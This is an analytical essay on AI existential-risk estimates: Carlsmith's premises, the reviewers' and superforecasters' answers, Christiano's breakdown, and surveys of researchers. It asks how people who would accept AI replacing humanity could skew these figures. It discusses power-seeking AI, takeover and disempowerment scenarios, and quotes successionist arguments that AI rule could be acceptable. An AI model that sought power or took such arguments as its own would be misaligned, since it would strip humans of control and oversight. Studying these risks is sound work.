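| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 13.5% |
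| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that these numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the probability of the sixth premise to 100% would have brought the total only to 5.4%, so he must have come to think that the events themselves were more likely.

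The first five premises describe a takeover without stating that it is bad. They cover only power that AI systems gain in ways people did not intend, so they exclude a handover that people wanted, which the Forecasting Research Institute's question about displacement would include. Premise five covers both takeovers that kill everyone and takeovers that leave people alive but powerless, so a single answer to premise six has to cover both. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which builds on Carlsmith's argument, also separates permanent disempowerment from existential catastrophe.

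Suppose two other people accept Carlsmith's first five probabilities but disagree with him about the sixth:

| | Disempowerment | Catastrophe, if disempowerment happens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.4% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Someone undecided | 5.4% | 50% | 2.7% |
| Someone who thinks most such futures acceptable | 5.4% | 10% | 0.5% |

The third person's total is about a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they make the same forecast. A fourth person could also arrive at 0.5% by giving premise five 4% instead of 40% and agreeing with Carlsmith on the rest. The third and fourth people have the same total, but their answers to the separate premises show that the third disagrees with Carlsmith about badness and the fourth disagrees about what will happen.

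The 95% is the probability that the loss would be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe, not the share of the future's value that would be lost.

### Why 95%

Carlsmith admits that he had not thought much about the sixth premise. He treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach, but invites readers to use their own definition. He notes, but does not resolve, a difficulty with Ord's wording, which depends on the futures that remain open to humanity. After a takeover, AI rulers could still create an excellent future if they wanted to, so in one sense that future would remain open, however unlikely they were to choose it.

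Carlsmith then considers reasons to be optimistic about AI rulers. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent systems would come to want what is right, because an AI programmed to lose at chess won't discover, as it gets smarter, that it ought to win or to reduce poverty instead. He finds it harder to judge whether powerful systems would cooperate with weaker ones for strategic reasons, but thinks it unwise to rely on this when the AIs would be so much more powerful than people. He also isn't reassured by the record of intelligent humans, who have committed atrocities. He mentions that the AIs might be conscious, feel pleasure or share some human aims, but doesn't examine these possibilities.

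Carlsmith thinks some AI systems may come to have just claims to political rights, and that sharing power with them may be right. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to stay in charge, but he wants people to make that choice knowingly, not have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

Several of these reasons are predictions about what AI systems would want and do, so the sixth premise isn't purely a value judgment. Carlsmith separates the takeover from what follows it, but he still uses one number for both what follows and how good it would be.

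### What the reviewers disagreed about

Open Philanthropy asked a number of philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve sets of answers are public, and nine of them have a usable figure for the sixth premise. One reviewer was Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose comments are in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Multiplying each person's first five answers gives the probability of disempowerment in the second column:

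| Reviewer | Disempowerment | Catastrophe, if disempowerment happens | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 32% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 13% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9% | 98% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 4.4% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous | 3.2% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 1.0% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.5% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 98% | 0.00002% |

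The reviewers disagreed mostly about the earlier premises. Their probabilities for the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, differ by a factor of about two, but their probabilities of disempowerment differ by a factor of about 80, even excluding Thorstad. He thought the sixth premise almost certain, so his tiny overall estimate comes entirely from thinking disempowerment very unlikely.

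Apart from Thorstad, the reviewers who thought disempowerment was more likely also tended to think it would be worse. This may be because someone who expects developers to find it very hard to control AI systems' goals will also expect those goals to be strange.

The other three reviewers are harder to compare. Nate Soares gave a 95% chance of existential catastrophe if APS systems can be built and aligning them is much harder (roughly premises one and three). He did not separate disempowerment from its badness. David Wallace gave no figure for the sixth premise. A second anonymous reviewer put its probability far below 0.1%, but may have misread the premise.

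Aschenbrenner gave the lowest usable figure, for two reasons. He expected people to fight and defeat any AI with terrible aims, so an AI that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might, for example, maximise GDP and neglect opera. He compared this to a disliked political party coming to power. He also thought an AI might well have better values than people. Evolution is a crude process and still produced human morality, so he saw no obvious reason why training could not produce morality in AI.

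Carlsmith replied that in most cases where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to prevent the takeover and failed. He expected the AIs' aims to be unrelated to what people care about, such as getting as many clicks as possible on a website, and saw no reason why training them for such aims would produce anything like human morality. Aschenbrenner was also more pessimistic than Carlsmith about a future under human control. He thought an AI that maximised GDP might do better than a humanity that stays "sedentary and decadent and stuck on this planet". Carlsmith accepted that enough pessimism about people makes a takeover less of a loss.

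Aschenbrenner's answers also overlap, which shows that asking about badness last doesn't stop respondents from considering it earlier. He gave the fifth premise 20%, explaining that he was mostly counting disempowerment that would be catastrophic, and then gave 50% for the chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. If he had counted only catastrophic cases in the fifth premise, the sixth should have been near 100% and his total about 1%, not 0.5%. He noticed the problem himself, and said he would have answered lower on the sixth premise if he had included milder takeovers in the fifth.

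Christian Tarsney's doubt about the sixth premise had more to do with ethics. He found it plausible that in some of these futures, people should have given the AI systems power but refused.

### The superforecasters' answers

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. Twenty-one of them, ten with expertise in AI, first answered alone in September 2022. They then discussed the questions as a team, and other superforecasters added their judgments. In May 2023 Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest answers. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

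| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

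The superforecasters thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would contain them. Multiplying the May 2023 medians gives a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, about a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.4%. Their answer to the sixth premise lowers the product further, to 0.2%. If they had accepted his 95%, the product would have been 0.5%, still far below his 5.1%. Like the reviewers, they disagreed with him mainly about what will happen, though their disagreement about the sixth premise was also considerable. (Their overall estimate is 1% and not 0.2% because it is the median of separate answers, and medians don't have to multiply neatly.)

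Probably few of the people who answered gave the sixth premise a probability near the median of 40%. In September 2022, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave 95% or more and eight gave 20% or less, counting one who wavered between less than 0.5% and 5%. When answers are this divided, a few new or changed ones can move the median a long way, which may be why it fell from 76.5% to 40%.

The AI experts' median estimate for this premise was 20%, while the non-experts' was at least 95%. The experts may have expected AI systems to treat people better, or they may have defined existential catastrophe more strictly. Both groups are too small for the difference to be strong evidence about AI experts in general.

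Carlsmith says the project made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. But he considers the sixth premise substantially a matter of ethics, so he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. This seems fair, since superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events, not by judging how good they are. Anyone who agrees can take the 0.5% chance of disempowerment and judge the sixth premise for themselves. Still, the premise is partly a prediction about how AI systems would behave, and the superforecasters' opinion on that deserves some weight.

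Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a mixed question: if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, will humanity go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI? The median answer was 6%. If a forecaster thought that only 40% of permanent disempowerments would be that bad, they would have to give disempowerment a 15% chance to reach 6%. The superforecasters may not have reasoned this way.

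### Whether many steps make the total too low

Some reviewers, including Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, worried that Carlsmith's method makes the risk look smaller than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so each extra step tends to lower the product. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. People may also estimate later steps without fully imagining that the earlier premises are true. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, governments have presumably failed to control them, and further failures should seem more likely.

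The conclusion can also be true when one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith accepts this point and says the product of his probabilities is a lower bound, to which he would add perhaps one or two percentage points.

He replied to the other worries that an argument with few steps can also mislead, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He tried a version with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. He also reworded the premises to be about things going well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He doubted that these checks did much to remove the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

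The three-premise version also mixes takeover and its badness in one question again. Its last premise is that misaligned systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", so readers can't tell from the 20% how likely Carlsmith thought disempowerment alone was.

Some of the answers suggest that the number of steps matters. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. One superforecaster's probabilities multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%, and another's multiply to 0.007%, compared with 5%. These people may have thought the steps were misleading, or they may have included catastrophes that happen in other ways. For most of the other respondents the two figures are close, though some may have calculated their overall estimate by multiplying their answers.

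Soares argued that survival could just as well be the outcome that needs many things to go right. Eli Lifland similarly wanted Carlsmith to ask how humanity could reach a lasting state of safety, not only how it could avoid a catastrophe. Both objections are to the forecast of disempowerment. Even if disempowerment is several times more likely than 5.4%, lowering the sixth premise from 95% to 50% will still cut the total nearly in half.

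### Christiano's separate estimates

Carlsmith's estimate doesn't show how likely people are to survive a takeover. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a list of estimates that separates takeover from death. By "AI takeover" he means a future in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. By "powerful AI" he means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

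| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without takeover, 15% in other ways |

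The three main figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Rearranging their parts gives five futures that don't overlap:

| Future | Probability | In the 22%? | In the 20%? | In the 46%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die within 10 years | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most humans live at least that long | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
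| No takeover or mass death, but the future is ruined in another way | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

This arrangement assumes all takeovers happen within ten years of powerful AI. Christiano says almost all of the takeover probability falls in that period. By "most humans" he means more than half, so the 20% is not a probability of extinction. Some takeovers in the second row might also kill most people later.

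Christiano says to treat these figures as having half a significant figure, and that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same thing on different days. Only the 15% for takeover by systems that humans build has much to do with his job. The figures account for people's efforts to prevent disaster. If nobody tried to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% to about 50%.

With separate figures, readers can accept Christiano's forecasts without accepting his view of which futures are ruined. Someone concerned only about most people dying soon can use the 20%. Someone who also considers every AI takeover a disaster would add the 11% for takeovers that most people live through, for a total of 31%. Someone who finds those takeovers acceptable but not the other ruined futures would instead add 15% to the 20%, for a total of 35%.

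Separate figures also make it easier to compare people's estimates. According to a commenter on Christiano's list, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has put his P(doom) at about 12% and the probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. If so, extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his P(doom). In Christiano's estimates, futures in which most people die soon make up 20 of the 46 percentage points, or 43%, and some of those futures have survivors. Christiano's 46% is almost four times Buterin's 12%, but much of the difference comes from futures in which most people stay alive.

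Christiano wrote the list largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. He had said there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline of an article by Al-Sibai, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of that range and did not mention takeover.

Christiano gives no scale of how bad each outcome would be. He writes that a takeover may not be an objectively terrible future, though he thinks it would be pretty bad in expectation. His 46% still includes the full probability of takeover. The figure therefore mixes probability with badness, and a reader who disagrees with it has to go back to the separate estimates behind it. His definition of takeover also depends partly on the AIs' values, because it excludes systems that rule the world but care a lot about helping people.

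The figures also don't show what life would be like for the survivors. Christiano thinks people would survive mainly because the AIs cared about them a little, which could mean a comfortable life or a very restricted one. Another commenter expected many people to live reasonable lives in about half of takeovers. The 15% for other ruined futures covers outcomes as different as permanent dystopias, unwise commitments and "driving ourselves crazy". One reader asked Christiano how the probability was spread across the ruined futures in which people stay alive, noting the enormous difference between the world of *1984* and one designed for torture.

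## Respondents who would accept replacement by AI

A successionist can be nearly certain that AI will take over and still answer 0% to a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, as the third person in the opening example did. If many respondents answer this way, a survey's risk figure is a poor guide to how likely they think takeover is. But a successionist could also give a higher figure, depending largely on why they would accept replacement and what the question asks.

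### Three views of replacement

Some people think replacement by AI would be good, because the AIs would be wiser, happier or more capable than humans. Others think it would make little difference to the long-run value of the world but would be terrible for the people who died. Still others object only to violence and would accept AIs that came to power peacefully, even if humans eventually died out.

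Philosophers who write about extinction separate the process of dying out from the state of the world afterwards. Jan Narveson saw nothing bad in people freely choosing not to have children, even if this ended the species. Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent so much happiness. A person who agrees with Sidgwick could still welcome AI successors, provided they were happy.

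Peaceful replacement can still be involuntary, or even deadly. In an online exchange on the subject, one commenter imagined AIs that lawfully multiply across the ocean floor and boil the oceans, killing nearly everyone as a side effect. People who object to violence can therefore disagree about such a future with people who object to deaths.

Suppose four respondents all make this forecast:

- 10%: AIs attack humanity and kill everyone.
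- 10%: AIs attack nobody, but pollution from their industries kills everyone.
- 20%: AIs take over peacefully, and people live comfortably, have few children and die out after two centuries.
- 60%: humans keep control, and nothing extremely bad happens.

They also agree that whenever humans die out, the AIs go on to build a flourishing civilisation. If they grade each future by their own values, they will answer as follows:

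| View of replacement | "Extremely bad" outcome | Existential catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a disaster | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Good | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Neutral in the long run, terrible for people now alive | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Bad only if violent | 10% | 0% or 10% | 40% |

The respondent who thinks replacement would be neutral in the long run reports a substantial risk in one column and none in the next. On Greaves's definition, an existential catastrophe has to destroy a large share of the future's expected value. The loss of eight billion lives would be a tiny share of that value if a flourishing civilisation then lasted for millions of years. This respondent could therefore sincerely call the deaths extremely bad and still put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0%. For someone who objects only to violence, the answer depends on whether they think a violent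 beginning would spoil the civilisation that followed.

### What Sutton, Hanson and Barnett have said

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method by which AI systems learn from rewards. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a highly critical article, he calls the succession from humans to AI "inevitable" and thinks people should not resist it. In a survey about when AI will displace humans, he would therefore count as expecting it, but he would presumably assign little probability to the "extremely bad" grade. His answer to a question about extinction is harder to guess, because AIs could become the leading power without humans dying out.

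The economist Robin Hanson has two reasons for worrying less about AI takeover than many others do. Since a public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, he has argued that a single AI system is unlikely to get far ahead of the others and seize the world. He also regards AIs as descendants of humanity, and expects even our biological descendants to have values that would seem alien to us. The first reason is a forecast that would lower his answer to nearly any question about sudden takeover, while the second would lower it only if the question asks how bad the outcome is. Nobody could tell from a single low answer how much each reason had contributed.

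Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, has written at length about both how likely AI takeover is and how bad it would be. He put his P(doom) "in the single digits" if doom means that AIs suddenly take over without our consent and quickly kill everyone. He would give a higher figure for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods.

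Barnett had a single-digit P(doom), but he expected that AIs would probably end up running things. In the future he considered most likely, the handover is gradual. Competition pushes people to give nearly every job to AIs, including management, which ends up "giving AIs effective control of the world". People who own no capital live on generous welfare payments, and the vast majority are materially better off than people were in 2023.

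His single-digit figure is low because he thinks the outcome is unlikely, however, not because he is indifferent to it. He considers the outcome terrible, has called human extinction "a devastating tragedy", and says he does not want an AI to replace him by force, so the word "successionist" fits him rather badly. His values would affect his answer more if the question were about existential catastrophe, because he does not think extinction caused by AI would be bad on a cosmic scale.

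Barnett argues that AIs wiping out humanity would differ from an asteroid wiping out complex life on Earth, because the AIs could carry on a civilisation and their lives might be as valuable as ours. He likens this to each human generation dying and being replaced by the next. In his view, the usual argument for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species over other minds. He adds that if AI is delayed, people alive today might die before it produces medicines that could have saved them. He thinks they have good reason to want AI sooner if the risk of extinction is fairly low, for instance below 15%.

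His critics reply that he has given no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. One argues that AIs will probably not care about what humans care about, so a universe they controlled would be worse by human standards. Barnett answers that an AI civilisation could be worth much more than ours or much less. He accepts that the case for delay would be stronger if AIs turned out not to be conscious, or if misaligned AI caused immense suffering. His view that replacement would be neutral in the long run therefore depends partly on what AI minds will be like, and not only on his values.

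He has also described a worse version of the gradual handover, in which the AIs' values drift until they stop obeying people, and humans lose power or die out. He thought this "somewhat likely", though not more likely than not, and said it would be very bad. The two versions begin in nearly the same way, so both would count in a question about whether AIs will gain effective control, but probably only this one would count in a question about extremely bad outcomes.

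Questions about disempowerment would be the hardest for Barnett to answer. In a 2024 discussion of the paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he complained that its definition of "disempowerment" was vague because it did not separate worse futures from one in which humans receive less than 1% of the world's income but still have a high standard of living. The comfortable future he expects would not count as "severe" disempowerment if he took the term to require misery, but if he took it to mean any great loss of power, that future could account for most of the probability he gives.

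These statements only partly support the suspicion that people who accept AI rule report low risk. Sutton's remarks suggest a large gap between how likely he thinks succession is and how bad he thinks it would be, but they don't include a risk estimate. Barnett's estimate is low, but mainly for reasons other than accepting AI rule. A participant in an online discussion of P(doom) is a clearer case. This person counted as doom only a universe full of AI "with no moral worth", so a takeover by AIs whose lives mattered would not raise their P(doom). Even so, they listed their own survival, and that of the people they care about, ahead of any hopes for the distant future.

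### How common the view is

No known representative survey measures how many AI researchers or members of the public would accept replacement by AI. Several surveys cover related questions. For example, in the US public surveys reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. Neither statement is about whether extinction or loss of control would be acceptable.

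The same research repeated a question from the pollster YouGov about how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. Someone who answers "not at all concerned" may think this won't happen, or may not mind if it does. Participants showed more moral concern for sentient AI than the researchers and a group of forecasters had predicted, and they tended to support basic protections for such systems. But a person can want to protect AIs from cruelty without wanting them to replace humans.

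In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. In one scenario, powerful AI systems with the wrong goals leave humans with less say in decisions. It ranked near the bottom for "extreme concern", far below deepfakes and manipulation of public opinion. This could mean that many researchers would not much mind a smaller role for humans, or that few expect it within thirty years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the answers cannot separate how disastrous a scenario would be from how likely it is.

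The best-known estimate of how many people in AI are successionists is an informal one by Andrew Critch, who has worked on AI risk for over a decade. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he writes that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity "probably doesn't deserve to survive" and that AI should replace it.

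Critch may have overestimated how common the view is, because he did not choose these colleagues at random and someone who says that humanity should die is easy to remember. But some people who hold the view probably keep quiet about it. If he spoke to 300 people, his range would be 3 to 30 of them.

Critch's definition also makes the figure hard to apply to surveys. He defines "successionism" as foreseeing that machines will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes, and accepting this. This excludes people who would welcome a slow succession over several centuries, but includes people who accept extinction without thinking it good. His list of motives begins with egoism and shortsightedness, and he compares people with these motives to tobacco and oil executives who put profit ahead of other people's lives. Such an egoist might well rate extinction as extremely bad and highly probable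 while continuing to build the technology.

Other motives on the list do involve a favourable view of replacement. Some people hate humanity for what it has done to the environment or to other species. Others would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, or regard AIs as humanity's children. Critch also suspects that many people will come to see something beautiful in humanity dying for the sake of an artificial loved one. People with these motives are more likely to answer a mixed question with a low number, but Critch doesn't estimate what share of his 1–10% they make up.

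Journalists have described the same group without counting it. Truthdig calls the wish to replace humans with "posthuman" beings fairly widespread in Silicon Valley and names Google co-founder Larry Page as an adherent. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports on a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who was used to dividing AI leaders into optimists about making AI serve human interests and "doomers" who want to stop developing it. Price presents the "cheerful apocalyptics" as a third camp.

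A remark at a gathering of successionists suggests that they see themselves as a small minority. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a 2026 article from Vox, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. When one speaker argued that AI could remain just a tool, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

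Successionists may have influence out of proportion to their numbers. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a 2026 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, notes that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs can shape decisions that affect everyone. Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, partly because he expects a small but increasingly powerful group of people, including successionists, to tolerate it. But surveys count a successionist who runs an AI laboratory the same as any other respondent, and AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few people from the leading companies.

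There is better evidence about a milder attitude. Eight of 21 superforecasters (38%) gave a probability of 20% or less that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The group was small, but this share is far higher than Critch's 10%. These eight were not necessarily successionists, but their doubts would lower their answers to a question that mixes the probability of takeover with its badness, much as successionist views would.

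### How far they could move a result

Successionists lower the mean of a survey according to how many of them there are and how far their answers fall below their forecasts:

**fall in the mean = share of respondents × (event probability − reported risk)**

If 10% of respondents answer 0% where their event probability is 20%, the mean falls by 2 percentage points (0.10 × 20). But successionists may think takeover much more likely than that, especially if they agree with Sutton that it is inevitable. The fall in the mean, in percentage points, would then be larger:

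| Share who answer 0% | Event probability 20% | Event probability 50% | Event probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 9 |

In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9% on the five-grade question. If 10% of respondents had given that outcome 0% while expecting takeover with 90% probability, counting takeover as extremely bad would double the mean to 18%. If the share of such respondents were at the low end of Critch's range, the mean would rise by less than one point, whatever probability they gave to takeover.

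The milder attitude could lower survey averages more than outright successionism because it may be more common. Suppose 38% of respondents give takeover a 20% chance but think it only 20% likely to be an existential catastrophe. Each would report a 4% risk, 16 points below their probability of takeover, which would lower the survey mean by about 6 points (0.38 × 16). Nobody knows whether AI researchers resemble the superforecasters in this respect.

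The median, by contrast, depends on how many successionists would otherwise have answered above it, not on how high their answers would have been. If 10% of respondents answered 0% but would otherwise have answered above the median, correcting their answers would raise the median to at most the 60th percentile of the original answers.

In the 2023 survey, the median answer to the general question about extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%. Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the 60th percentile is at least 10%. It is probably exactly 10%, because people favour round numbers and the 75th percentile is only about 20%. Correcting the answers of 10% of respondents could therefore double the median.

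Even fewer people would be enough to bring the median to 10%. Since 47% already answered 10% or more, it would take only another 3%, or about 40 of the 1,321 people who answered, which is well within Critch's range.

The five-grade question is less sensitive to how these respondents answer. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least 10% on the worst grade, so another 12% would have to raise their answers to that level before the median reached 10%. Even the largest share of successionists in Critch's range would be too small to cause that.

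Nearly half the answers to the general question were already at 10% or above, so a small shift in answers could move the median, whatever the reason for the shift. The median from the 2024 round is just as easy to move. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% when the three versions of the question are combined. If about 15 of that 51% had answered 5% instead, the combined median would have dropped below 10%.

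### Why the effect is probably smaller

These calculations assume that successionists answer 0%. They have the least reason to do so on the general question, where a few of them could double the median, because if they read it literally, they must report any chance of extinction, even if they would welcome it. Only those who expect humans to survive and live comfortably under AI rule have much reason to give a low answer. Answers to the five-grade question depend more on the respondent's values, but its median is harder to change.

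The distribution of answers limits how many successionists could have given 0% on the general question. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of individual estimates in 2023 began at 0%, so at least about one respondent in twenty answered 0% or close to it. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, probably from 1% to 20%. If so, no more than about a quarter of respondents answered below 1%. If successionists made up 10% of the sample and all answered 0%, they would account for at least two fifths of the answers below 1%.

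That would leave limited room for people who don't believe that AI will take over, and there seem to be many of them. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Almost 11% answered "almost entirely", and another 44% "to a large extent". A researcher who thinks the concerns rest entirely on a mistake has a clear reason to answer 0%, even without wanting AI successors.

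Researchers also doubted one of the main steps towards takeover. AI Impacts asked how likely at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 are to have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, "Take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. A respondent who doubts that AI systems will seek power should think takeover by force unlikely, however good or bad they think it would be.

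A low number is weak evidence that a respondent accepts replacement. Suppose 5% of respondents are successionists, 15% are sceptics, and both groups answer 0%. Three quarters of the zeros then come from sceptics, so an analyst who treated every zero as a hidden forecast of takeover would produce a corrected risk that is far too high.

A high estimate of AI risk can also come from someone who would accept replacement by AI. *Why They Disagree (2025)*, which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, classes as pessimistic the idea that AI makes humans obsolete and becomes their successor species. It found seven such chains from six speakers. The chains run from an AI that matches human abilities to one that dominates the earth, a forecast that a person could make with dread or enthusiasm. An enthusiast who makes this forecast would look like a pessimist on a survey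 about extinction or displacement.

People who fear a future under human control may report more risk than others even on a mixed question. A respondent might give a 30% chance to a peaceful AI takeover that she would welcome, and a 70% chance to humans staying in charge. If she thinks human rule has a 50% chance of going terribly, through permanent dictatorship or the mass exploitation of conscious AI systems, she would put 35% on an "extremely bad" outcome. That is seven times the median researcher's figure, and none of it comes from AI takeover. Adding more people like her to a survey would raise its average risk estimate.

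## Asking about likelihood and badness separately

Few surveys ask separately how likely an AI takeover is and how bad it would be, though this is the obvious way to find out what a low risk estimate means. Many ask how concerned people are, which makes likelihood and badness even harder to tell apart, because a level of concern isn't a probability.

### Questions about concern

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserve. Grace and colleagues report that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

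Deepfakes already exist, so respondents can be nearly certain that there will be more of them. An engineered virus is less certain but could kill millions of people. A respondent who chooses "extreme concern" for both may be reacting to the likelihood of deepfakes and the badness of the virus, so the results can't separate likelihood from badness.

Other surveys have the same limitation. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares practitioners with the public, found that inaccurate information was one of the most pressing concerns, as Pew Research Center did in 2025. People may be concerned about it because they think it will do more harm than an AI takeover, or only because they think it is far more likely.

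Questions about priorities combine even more judgments. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of US voters agreed with this sentence in a poll that July, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. A student who disagreed might have thought that extinction was very unlikely or that governments could do nothing to prevent it. A successionist, who thinks it would be good for AI to replace humanity, could disagree while being certain that extinction was coming.

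Some researchers ask for several ratings of the same scenario. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public separately rated the risk, benefit and value of scenarios for AI in ten years' time, such as that it "decides about our death". The risk rating is still ambiguous, because people use "risk" for both the chance and the amount of harm.

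### Why 3% and 5% can both be right

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

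O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

The UCL result is compatible with AI Impacts' surveys, which found medians of 5% to 10% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. UCL's 3.4% is a share of answers, whereas AI Impacts' medians are probabilities. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance, but worry more about criminals misusing AI, which they consider certain. The median probability is then 5%, and nobody names existential risk as their main worry. If they all gave it a 1% chance and had no other worries about AI, everyone would name it, but the median would be 1%.

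Respondents also had to decide what "most worries you" means. Someone who multiplied probabilities by deaths would probably name extinction, because a 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths. But few people worry this way, and a researcher who sees students cheating with AI every week may well write about cheating instead.

The existential risk category was also fairly narrow, because the UCL team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Each answer could be in up to three categories, so the share in existential risk or either of these two categories was between 4.0% and 8.4%. Not all of these answers were about takeover. For example, one person in the "alignment and control" category worried about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it was aligned with our interests.

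Some evidence suggests that people's forecasts affected their answers. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it isn't. One respondent who worried about how people would use AI wrote that "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" was not a worry. This person seems to think takeover is unlikely, but most answers don't indicate how likely the respondent thought it was.

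Karanam's "suggests not" goes too far, because people who can choose only one worry may have others. When AI Impacts let researchers rate each scenario separately, more than 30% had substantial or extreme concern about even the lowest-rated one.

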